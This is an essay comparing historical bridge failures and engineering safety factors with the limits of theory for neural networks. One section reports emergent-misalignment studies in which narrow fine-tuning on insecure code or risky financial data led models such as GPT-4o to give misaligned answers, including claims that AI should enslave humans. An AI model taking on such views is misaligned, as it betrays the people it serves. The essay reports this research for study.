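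At Tariffville, Connecticut, a bridge whose timbers depended on iron rods collapsed under a train. Later tests showed that the rods broke at 47,560 psi, while traffic could put 22,000 psi on them, which gave a safety factor of nearly 2.2 against breaking. But the iron began to deform permanently at only 19,000 psi, so the factor against yielding was 0.86. Vose complained that the usual "factor of safety" was based on the stress at which iron breaks, when it should have been based on the stress at which it yields. The iron was also brittle and snapped under one blow of a hammer.

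The worst of these disasters happened at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, and killed about eighty people. According to Structure magazine, Amasa Stone, the railway's president, had built many wooden bridges to his brother-in-law's patented design, and then built this one in iron. Ohio legislators who investigated found safety factors as low as 1.6 and 1.2 in some parts, assuming a stationary train. Vose reckoned that a fast train strained a bridge about twice as much. McCullough thought that derailed wheels had probably torn up the floor, while the legislators blamed faults in the original construction. The bridge had carried trains for eleven years, and the legislators were surprised that it had lasted so long.

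Vose's cases support the defenders' view of testing, since clean records and load tests were both nearly worthless as evidence that a bridge was safe. They give less support to the idea that theory makes people safe, because theory didn't help a county that never asked an engineer to use it.

### Quebec, 1907

Some bridges fell even though well-known engineers had done the calculations. The Quebec Bridge was meant to have the world's longest cantilever span, with two steel arms reaching over the St Lawrence River to carry a section between them. Its main span was to be 1,800 feet (549 metres), almost 100 feet longer than that of the Forth Bridge in Scotland. It collapsed during construction in August 1907 with 86 workers on it. The engineer Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that only 11 survived.

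The designers made two separate mistakes. First, they estimated the steel's weight for a shorter span and did not recalculate it when they lengthened the bridge, so the real weight was about a fifth higher than their estimate. The London Review of Books' *To Forgive Design* attributes the collapse directly to this mistake. But a safety factor can cover an error of that size. Increasing the load by a fifth reduces a factor of 1.67 to about 1.4.

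The other mistake concerned buckling. The long members along the bottom of each arm were in compression, and each consisted of four upright steel ribs joined by light diagonal bars, called latticing. A slender member's buckling load is proportional to its bending stiffness, and the stiffness of a plate grows with the cube of its thickness. Four plates that act as one solid block are therefore 16 times as stiff as four plates bending separately (4³ = 64, against 4 × 1³ = 4), and gaps between the plates make the difference greater still. The member's strength therefore depended on the latticing that made the ribs act together. The latticing was too weak, and engineers had no well-tested rule for how strong to make it. The designers had calculated their safety factor from the strength of the steel, so it did not cover this kind of failure.

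The ribs began to bend visibly in the weeks before the collapse. Petroski notes that the chief designer, Peter Szlapka, had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs when he visited. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, never visited the construction site.

The royal commission blamed the judgment of both men, but also concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. It thought they could still build a safe one by using much more metal. The replacement is far heavier. Its centre section fell into the river during lifting in 1916 and killed more workers, but the completed bridge still stands. The commission's advice shows that a larger safety margin can make up for a gap in theory when engineers know that the gap exists and roughly where it is.

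### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, did not know that their theory was incomplete. The bridge opened in July 1940 with the third-longest suspended span in the world and an unusually narrow, shallow deck. That November, it twisted apart in a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

Strength against a steady wind was not the problem, and investigators found that the bridge could safely resist the steady forces that designers normally considered. A 42 mph wind pushes only 18% as hard as one of 100 mph. The danger came from the way the moving deck changed the flow of air around it. A simplified equation for the twist, x, is

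m x″ + (c − a) x′ + k x = 0

Here x′ is the speed of the twist, x″ is its acceleration, m is the deck's resistance to being set in motion, and k is its stiffness. The damping, c, takes energy out of the motion, while a is the rate at which the wind puts energy in. At low wind speeds a is smaller than c and any twist dies away, but when the wind is strong enough for a to exceed c, each swing is bigger than the last.

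If each swing is 5% bigger than the last and the deck twists 12 times a minute, about the rate at Tacoma, the twist doubles in 14 swings. A deck that could survive twice as much twisting would therefore last about 70 seconds longer. The Tacoma deck moved in a more complicated way and lasted about an hour, but the example shows why a safety factor on strength is almost useless against this kind of failure. Engineers need a different safety factor, which is the wind speed at which the twisting would start divided by the highest wind speed they expect.

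Earlier builders had known part of this. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling studied suspension bridges that had fallen in the wind and added diagonal cables to his own to restrain any motion. The Tacoma bridge fell almost exactly a century after Roebling worked out the problem (Salon, 2012). According to Petroski, later designers considered the cables redundant and left them out.

Engineers also had warnings, because by the end of the 1930s the decks of several new bridges were moving unexpectedly. They tied the decks down with extra cables, but could not agree whether to run these from the bottom of the tower up to the main cable or from the top of the tower down to the deck, because nobody fully understood the motion.

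### The Carola Bridge, 2024

On 11 September 2024, about 100 metres of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the River Elbe during the night. The collapsed section carried tram tracks, and a tram had crossed minutes earlier, but nobody was hurt. The bridge had been in use since 1971.

The bridge was made of prestressed concrete. Builders run steel cables, called tendons, through the concrete and pull them tight, which squeezes the concrete and stops it from cracking under load. The engineer Steffen Marx, who led the official investigation, found that moisture had reached the tendons during construction. Corrosion released hydrogen, which got into the steel and started tiny cracks, and decades of traffic made them grow. This type of steel was particularly vulnerable to such cracking. More than two thirds of the tendons were badly damaged where the bridge broke.

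If strength is proportional to the amount of sound steel, a bridge with a safety factor of 1.67 can lose 40% of its steel before it can no longer carry its design load. The extra steel at Dresden probably kept the bridge standing for many more years. Trams also kept crossing safely while the tendons were breaking, so the traffic record showed no problem until the collapse. Inspectors could not see the tendons inside the concrete, and the usual signs of damage were slight.

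German engineers had known about this kind of corrosion for decades, so the theory existed, unlike at Tacoma, but they had no measurement of how far the damage had gone in this bridge. After the collapse, they fixed microphones to the two parallel decks still standing and heard wires breaking there too, and the city demolished both.

### Successful designs stretched too far

Paul Sibly, a doctoral student in London, looked for a common history behind such failures. In a 1977 thesis, he examined four kinds of metal bridge that had ended in a famous collapse. He argued that engineers start cautiously with a new type, gain confidence as it succeeds, and make it longer or lighter until an effect they could previously ignore brings one down. He and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, also noticed that the collapses came about thirty years apart. Discover lists five, with the 1970 failures of steel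 box girders, which are hollow beams made of thin plates, as the last:

| Year | Bridge | Type | What the designers missed or misjudged | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Chester | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron bars | Brittleness of cast iron | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Dundee | Iron truss | Force of the wind | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec | Steel cantilever | Buckling of latticed members | 28 |
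| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | Suspension | Wind-driven oscillation | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates | 30 |

The Dee Bridge fits Sibly's account best. At almost 100 feet, it had the longest span of its type. A government inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846, and more or less admitted that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. He inferred from the record of shorter bridges that a longer one would be safe, which the defenders say nobody should do. The bridge fell the next year, just after workers had added a load of gravel. The Open University's *Early disasters* attributes the failure to designers who had not considered how brittle cast iron is.

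The box girders fit too. Firth recalls in *Learning from history* that the type was fairly new, had developed rapidly in the 1960s, and was being used by many designers when two examples collapsed during construction, killing 4 people in Wales and 35 in Melbourne. The Tay Bridge is a poor match. It was the longest bridge in the world, but none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it. The president of the court of inquiry also called it badly built and badly maintained, and a recent study of old photographs found signs of metal fatigue.

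Sibly's examples show that stretching existing designs can cause failures, but not how common such failures are, because he set out to study failures of this kind. They also happen outside bridge building. In the Second World War, welded steel Liberty ships broke up in conditions that would not have threatened the older riveted ships (AISC, 2006).

The thirty-year rhythm is much weaker, because the disasters were chosen from a long list, with room for other choices. If Ashtabula replaces the Tay, the gaps become 29, 31, 33 and 30 years, which are even more regular. The chance that three random dates between 1847 and 1970 would leave every gap at least 28 years long is about 1 in 1,400, but that figure doesn't account for how the dates were chosen.

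A forecast is a fairer test than a list of past events. In the early 1990s, Petroski extended the pattern to suggest that a major failure might happen around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers. By 2004 no completed bridge of that type had failed catastrophically. He then counted toward his forecast two new footbridges, in London and Paris, that had swayed so badly they had to close within days of opening. When a motorway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that it might still be in the forecast's range. A prediction is hard to refute if the wrong type of bridge can satisfy it, with or without a collapse. Alan Hayward also questioned the cycle in *Comment and Reply* (Hayward and Brady, 2013).

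### How often bridges fail, and why

Famous collapses are a biased sample, because they are the ones engineers learned from. Most failures have more ordinary causes. Wardhana and Hadipriono's *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003) covers 503 failures from 1989 to 2000. Floods and scour, in which moving water washes away the ground under a bridge's foundations, caused just over half. Collisions caused about 12%, and mistakes in design or construction only a few per cent.

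That is about 42 failures a year, almost the same as Vose's forty, but the United States now has some 600,000 highway bridges. The yearly risk is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.35% over fifty years, roughly fifty times the Eurocode's target. The comparison is loose, because many American bridges are old and most of the failures were not simple cases of load exceeding strength, but it does show that the calculated figure leaves out much of the risk.

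A smaller survey, *Frequency of Railway Bridge Damage*, followed 5,500 miles of American railway for ten years and recorded 68 cases of serious damage. The causes were fires, floods, derailments, collisions and badly loaded trains, not weaknesses in the theory of beams. The chance of serious damage was 0.16% per bridge per year, or nearly 8% over fifty years. The chance of collapse was lower, because most damaged bridges don't fall.

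Human error matters most during construction. Calgaro (2011), in *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes*, estimated that about one bridge under construction fails each week worldwide, most often because of human error and poor supervision. Calgaro, who chaired the committee responsible for the Eurocodes, acknowledged that their partial factors cover only "small errors" and that there is no clear line between small and gross errors. He preferred robust design as protection against unknown dangers.

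Engineers can also calculate some of the accidental risks, if they think to. Björnsson (2015), in *Holistic approach in engineering design*, simulated lorries leaving Swedish roads and hitting bridge columns, and found that a column designed with the Eurocode's standard impact loads was not safe enough. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six workers. American engineers had had a method for calculating this risk since 1991, but the bridge's owner had never used it. Federal investigators applied it afterwards and found that the risk was almost 30 times the accepted limit.

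Despite such failures, structures have been very safe for the public overall. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, gives an average of 14 deaths a year from structural failure in Britain in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. An hour in a car was about 28,000 times as dangerous as an hour's exposure to structural failure. Thoft-Christensen credits this safety mainly to experience, as BSI does for its safety factors, but experience had also taught engineers to do the calculations that Vose's county commissioners had skipped.

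### What people conclude about AI

Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley, thinks AI is at the stage bridge building was at before civil engineering existed. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), he described an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots near the baby's heart and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the link between spots and risk came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine, and concluded that the newer machine was probably showing noise as spots. The baby was healthy, but Jordan worried that doctors around the world were giving other parents the same warning, and that some would choose a risky test as a result. He argued that people were building large systems out of data and algorithms without an engineering discipline that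 would catch such errors.

In 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said in an award speech at a leading machine learning conference that the field had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real advances in metalworking, glass and dyes, but said their theories were wrong, and he did not want systems used in health care to rely on that kind of knowledge. One of his examples was a network that stopped working after someone changed how a software library rounded numbers.

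Yann LeCun replied that Rahimi was wrong about history, because the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the theory was unsatisfactory, even though the networks worked.

LeCun is right that useful inventions often come before the theory that explains them. The medieval arch is a better example than any he gave, because it was safe as well as useful. But iron bridges were also useful before engineers understood them well, and many people died when they failed. Builders could copy the arch's proportions at any size. We can't determine from the history of bridges whether anything about trained networks can be scaled up as safely.

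In an online discussion of AI safety, two researchers disagreed about whether a proof of safety would have helped with bridges. One argued that, before any bridge had fallen from resonance (the build-up of motion when a force pushes in time with a structure's natural swing), such a proof would have been impossible or relied on unrealistic assumptions. The other replied that resonance follows from the simplest equations for a spring, and that a proof covering every force within a stated range of sizes and frequencies would have ruled it out, even if nobody had thought of resonance specifically.

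Engineers knew about resonance by 2000, but people walking also push sideways, at half the frequency of their footsteps. The designers of the London and Paris footbridges had left that force out because it had never caused trouble. Before the Paris bridge opened, its engineers had even tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat. When the bridges began to sway, people fell into step with the motion to keep their balance, and so pushed harder. The equations were good enough to prove safety under the assumed load, but the assumption was wrong. At Tacoma too, the force came from the deck's own motion, so it would not have appeared on a list of outside forces. These cases support the sceptic's view that such proofs usually go wrong in their assumptions, though the other researcher is right that others can check an assumption once somebody writes it down.

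The London bridge reopened in 2002 with devices that damp its motion, and nobody had died. Bridge engineers have been able to learn from failures largely because most failures kill nobody, or at least affect only one bridge at a time. After the Tay disaster, engineers designed for much stronger winds. When the cables of many cable-stayed bridges vibrated in the 1990s, at one Chinese bridge by as much as 4 feet, engineers added dampers before any of the bridges fell.

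But engineers don't always learn from small failures. Vose described an iron span at Wilmington, Illinois, that dropped three coal cars into a river in 1879. Because the cars were empty and nobody was hurt, the failure drew no comment. In the 1930s, engineers tied down bridge decks that moved, but they didn't fully understand the movement and kept building narrower decks. Petroski worried in 2004 that dampers on cable-stayed bridges were encouraging the same confidence, since nobody fully understood those bridges' vibrations either.

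A developer can correct every copy of an AI system with one update, whereas engineers had to strengthen box-girder bridges one by one. But identical copies share the same faults, so an unusual input that reaches all of them on the same day can make them all fail. Two bridges of the same design stand on different ground and carry different traffic, and the weaker one usually falls first.

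## What theories of training predict about a neural network

Several theories of how networks learn use measurements to make numerical predictions, as mechanics does for beams, and some of these predictions are very accurate. But most of them are about a network's average error, while safety questions are usually about what the network will do in a particular situation.

### How misleading a training score can be

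A network that makes few errors on its training examples may have learned something general or may have memorized the examples. A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse the network can do on new examples from the same source.

One simple bound depends on how many different networks the training could have produced. If k bits (zeros or ones) are enough to specify the result, training chose among at most 2ᵏ networks. The argument then has three steps:

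1. Suppose someone picks one network before seeing any examples and measures its error rate on m of them. The chance that the measured rate is more than ε below the true rate is at most e^(−2mε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.
2. Training picks the network after seeing the examples, so it may pick one that did well by luck. The chance that at least one of the 2ᵏ networks looks better than it is by more than ε is at most 2ᵏ × e^(−2mε²).
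3. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ measured error + √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, in which networks can have descriptions of different lengths and networks with shorter descriptions get tighter bounds. Intuitively, a short description has no room for thousands of memorised answers.

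In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied bounds of this kind to safety judges, which are language models that classify another model's replies as safe or unsafe. In one case, they kept an existing judge's 8 billion weights fixed and trained only an adjustment to them that takes 80 bits to write down. The original weights don't count towards k because they don't depend on the new examples.

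The largest collection had 300,567 examples. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so k ln 2 + ln(1/δ) is 55.5 + 3.0, or about 58. The bound then adds √(58/(2 × 300,567)), about 1 percentage point, to the measured error. With the smallest collection, 792 examples, it adds 19 points. A standard adjustment takes at least 800,000 bits, which would add 96 points even with the largest collection and make the bound useless.

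Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula to certify upper limits of 17% to 23% on the error rates of five judges with compact adjustments, for replies like those in the largest collection. Most of each limit comes from errors the judges actually made. The compact adjustments raised the error rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with standard ones.

If a judge made no errors on its m training examples, the same counting argument gives a 95% upper limit of about 58/m on its error rate. This is the surgeons' 3/n rule with 58 in place of 3, because the judge is tested on the same examples used to train it. Meeting the bridge target of 7 in 100,000 would take about 810,000 examples without an error, compared with 41,000 for a judge fixed in advance.

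Testing the network on held-out examples, which it never saw in training, is therefore usually more informative. With 792 held-out examples, the allowance falls from 19 points to 4. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) likewise reports that the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are scarce, and that a bound lets developers train on all of the data.

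All these figures, including those for held-out tests, depend on the assumption that the examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same source. Lamb and colleagues count any change to the model under review, its standing instructions or the mix of users' requests as distribution shift, which their certificates don't cover. This bound has no input for a new kind of request, whereas engineers can enter the load from a heavier lorry into the formula for a steel beam.

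### Bounds for whole language models

A whole language model takes billions of bits to describe, so a useful bound needs an enormous number of examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds by counting each document as an example. To make the descriptions short enough, they had to compress the models so severely that the models produced ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which gave them up to 1.2 trillion examples. Each token depends on the ones before it, but a related inequality allows for that dependence.

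They bounded the loss, the usual measure of error in predicting the next token. A loss of b bits means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among 2ᵇ equally likely tokens. For compressed versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they obtained these upper limits:

| Model | Loss, bits per token | Equally likely tokens | First guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 19 | 47.5% |
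| 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 23 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 84 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 32,000 | 99.99% |

The largest model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee, because it takes the most bits to describe. The guarantees are therefore a poor guide to which model is better.

Developers often train larger models on more text, at roughly 20 tokens per weight, so k and m grow together. Finzi and colleagues showed that the bound then improves with size, partly because a larger model's loss varies less from token to token. For a typical model, the bound is 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) above a measured loss of about 2. The measured loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, compared with 45 for the bound and 50,000 for random guessing. In practice, the gap between training loss and loss on new text is usually tiny, so the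 bound is correct but greatly overestimates the gap.

Both token-level bounds apply to a freshly drawn next token after passages in the training text, but not to new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity still matters because an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. However, they compared only a few models, and performance improved with model size, so a high correlation was likely whatever the explanation.

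Guarantees can come much closer to measured performance when k covers only a small adjustment, as it did for the safety judges. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy, but 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the answers to its training problems. But for problems from a different source, the method requires labelled examples from that source, and the bound then amounts to an ordinary test.

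### Forecasting the loss of a larger network

Before paying for a large training run, developers want to know how good the result will be. They train a series of small networks, plot the loss against computing power, and extend the curve using a scaling law. The usual form is

L = E + A/x^α

Here L is the loss and x is the computing power, the number of weights or the amount of data. E is a floor that the loss approaches as x grows, and A and α are constants fitted to the small runs.

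Suppose that runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.24, which is 60% as much. On a curve of this form, each further tenfold increase brings 60% of the previous improvement, so the next two falls are 0.144 and 0.086. The floor is 2.00 and α is 0.22. The last column below shows how the forecast changes if the third run comes out 0.02 too high, perhaps because of an unlucky random start:

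| Computing power | Loss | Loss with an error in the third run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 (measured) | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 100 (measured) | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.22 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.13 | 2.19 |

The error has tripled at 10,000 units. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) attributes such errors to random starts, limited tuning and measurement noise. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how uncertainty grows with distance from the small runs, and warns that changing the data or the training method can change the curve itself.

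Forecasts based on many more than three runs can be very accurate. *Predictable Scale* (2025) presents a formula, fitted to small language models, that predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion weights to within 0.47%. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the losses of five particle-physics networks, each to within 1%, although they were trained with up to 113 times as much computing power as any network in the fit. *InfoLaw* (2026) adds the mixture of training data as an input. Its average error was 0.15% on mixtures and model sizes outside the fit, with models of up to 7 billion weights. A scaling law can therefore cover a change in conditions if that change is one of its inputs.

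These percentages make the predictions look a little better than they are, because most of the loss is the floor. In the example above, a 0.5% error at 10,000 units is about 0.011, which is 8% of the remaining distance to the floor.

The choice of formula also matters. The best-known one, DeepMind's Chinchilla law, has separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

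L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The law's average error on the forecasts in *Predictable Scale* was 2.68%, compared with 0.50% for the newer formula. *Skaling* (2026), from researchers at Meta, traces the law's errors at the extremes to its assumption that the number of weights and the amount of data affect the loss independently. Modeling the two effects as linked reduced the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

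*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that a program used for one of the original fits had stopped too early. Such narrow published margins of error would have required more than 600,000 experiments, though DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The law's practical advice on dividing computing power between weights and data held up in later checks, including those in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

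Galileo derived his argument about size from geometry, and Bažant derived his law for deep concrete beams from energy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nobody can yet reliably predict α from a description of a network's data and design. In this respect, scaling laws are more like the old American shear formula, which fitted its tests well but failed for deeper beams. Scaling laws have extrapolated better than that formula did, but without an explanation of the curve, it is hard to know where they will stop holding.

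Users care about more than loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts accuracy on benchmarks, which is closer to what they see. Its forecasts had an average error below 3 points for runs using up to 6.7 times the computing power of the runs they were fitted to. Rare behaviour is much harder to forecast from an average. A fault that added 10 nats to the loss on one token in a million would raise the average by only 0.00001 nats, far less than the error of any of these forecasts.

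### A scale model for training settings

Engineers can learn about a large structure from a small model if they keep the right quantities the same. For a fluid in a pipe, one such quantity is the Reynolds number, speed × diameter × density ÷ viscosity. It determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent, so halving the diameter and doubling the speed leaves the type of flow unchanged.

Researchers have found something similar for a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate for a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

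Suppose a unit multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each input is about 1, and a training step moves every weight by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the output, so the output rises by about 0.1. In a unit with 10,000 inputs, the same step raises the output by about 10, which could easily wreck the network. Dividing the step by 100 brings the change back to about 0.1. The random starting weights need a different correction, because random contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of the number of inputs.

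Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules that makes such corrections throughout the network. According to *u-μP* (2024), parts of a very wide network blow up or stop learning under the standard rules, and μP prevents both.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues showed how to use this. They searched for good settings on a network with 40 million weights, then used them to train a language model with 6.7 billion, nearly 170 times as many. The search took about 7% as much computation as one full training run, according to *σTransfer* (2026).

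The underlying theory describes what happens as width approaches infinity, and Simon and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) summarises other researchers' findings that the method works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights.

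People also disagree about how useful it has been. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a company announcement of the paper by Simon and colleagues, says developers now use μP in production-scale training. A reviewer on an AI safety forum had heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models. The reviewer accepted that μP was a notable exception to the field's lack of practical results, but thought people could have found the same rules through experiments or toy models.

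Even when the method works perfectly, it carries over only training settings, such as the learning rate, to the large network. Developers still have to train the network and test it to find out which questions it will answer badly.

### A possible mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

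1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Networks without any nonlinear steps, for instance, learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and realistic networks often do much the same.
2. Networks become easier to analyse as their size approaches infinity, as gases do when the number of molecules is very large. μP came out of this work.
3. Simple formulas describe some overall quantities, such as the loss in a scaling law.
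4. Researchers can separate the effects of different training settings and work out how each should change with the others.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures if they start from the same random noise.

One of the formulas resembles the equation for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl, L = sx²/2, where x is a weight's distance from its best value and s is the sharpness of the curve. A training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If ηs is above 2, each step overshoots the best value and lands farther from it than before. If ηs is 2.05, the distance grows by 5% with each step.

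In real networks, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. Above it, the weights swing back and forth by growing amounts, and because the loss isn't a perfect bowl, these swings push the weights towards flatter regions. If the learning rate is 0.01, the theory predicts that the sharpness will level off near 200. Experiments on several network designs have confirmed the pattern. However, it applies to training that uses every example in every step, and developers of large models use a small batch at a time.

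Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Averages can still be useful for safety, since structural engineers use them to calculate a reliability index. The more serious problem is that learning mechanics mostly predicts quantities such as loss and sharpness, which don't determine whether a language model will give someone dangerous advice, whereas resistance and load do determine whether a cable snaps.

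The paper describes the training and use of large models as still "more alchemy than science", which is close to what Rahimi said in 2017. It compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behavior to psychology. Even a complete learning mechanics would therefore leave much of the work on behavior to the other two fields.

The forum reviewer thought the paper argued more convincingly that some theory would exist than that the theory would be broad or useful. Most of the results explained what experimenters already knew. Learning mechanics also isn't meant to determine what a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one.

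A commenter argued instead that theories of training had become quite sophisticated, and that their failure to help with the largest language models suggested researchers should study the structure of data. The reviewer replied that a rock learns nothing from any amount of text, so generalization depends on the learner as well as the data.

Another reviewer, who works on learning mechanics, was more enthusiastic. Physicists usually have to infer basic laws from limited measurements, but neural network researchers already know the exact rule that changes each weight and can record every weight at every training step. However, this reviewer had not yet found a satisfying theory of data.

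Engineers can describe a storm by its wind speed and calculate the force on a bridge's deck. Without a theory of data, nobody has a comparable way to describe an unfamiliar request to a language model, so developers could not predict the model's response even with a complete account of how training changes its weights.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reported that the same training process can produce many networks that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use.

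A very small network might estimate the width of cracks in a steel bridge from photographs. Its inputs are the width of the dark line, x₁, and the width of the rust stain around it, x₂. Its output is ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are its weights. In every training photograph, both measurements happen to equal the true width, so any weights that satisfy a + b = 1 give perfect answers on those photographs.

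Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. A network that starts with a = 0.3 and b = −0.1 ends with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. One that starts with a = −0.2 and b = 0.4 ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Both make no errors on any test made from similar photographs. For a 10-millimetre crack that has not had time to rust, the first network gives 7 millimetres and the second gives 2.

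A generalization bound would hold for both networks, because the fresh crack comes from a different source than the training photographs. Someone who knew the starting weights could have predicted both wrong answers exactly, but only if they had also noticed that cracks and rust always appeared together in the photographs and expected a case in which they didn't. A language model's training text contains far too many such coincidences for anyone to list.

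This problem may be smaller in today's large networks. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different random starting weights, designs and even training data develop more similar internal representations as they become larger and more capable. They add that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity, and that nobody knows how widely it holds. Similar networks could also make the same mistake.

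### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

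Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A survey of experts before publication had failed to predict it.

Later experiments produced the effect with other models and other kinds of training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

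None of the theories above would have predicted the problem. A generalization bound for the insecure code could guarantee that the model would keep writing insecure code in response to similar requests, and a scaling law could forecast its loss on that code. Both could be correct, but neither would cover the questions that revealed the problem, because those came from outside the training source.

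The change is partly predictable, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They recorded a model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training and used it to partly predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. This comes closer than a scaling law to predicting how a model will act in particular cases, but it still requires someone to think of the questions first.

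Good behaviour also spreads beyond the examples used in training. Before its financial training, the Llama model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions, although its developers are unlikely to have trained it on most of them. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models trained almost entirely on English instructions also followed instructions in other languages. OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred harmless answers could largely reverse emergent misalignment. In the financial experiment, shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty, using a pattern taken from the original model, roughly halved the share of misaligned answers.

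The critics are therefore right that tests can be informative about inputs nobody has tried. If good conduct didn't usually carry over to new inputs, language models would be useless for most requests, since few exactly match a training example. But developers know this mainly from experience, as medieval builders knew their rules of proportion, and the experts in the survey did not foresee that training a model on a few thousand pieces of bad code would change its answers about humanity.

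## Explaining a finished network from its internal parts

An engineer can work out how much a steel truss can carry from the sizes of its members, the strength of the steel and the rules of mechanics, without a theory of how steelworks roll beams. Someone might analyse a trained network in the same way. In one respect this should be easier, because anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight exactly, while the engineer has to estimate the steel's strength from samples. The hard part is working out what billions of weights do together.

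Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a finished network by identifying the computations inside it. They usually begin by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve in a picture. They then trace how earlier features combine into later ones. To check the explanation, they delete or change a part of the network and see whether the output changes as predicted.

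### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained a network with about 8,300 weights that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained it 151 times from different random starts, and the resulting networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

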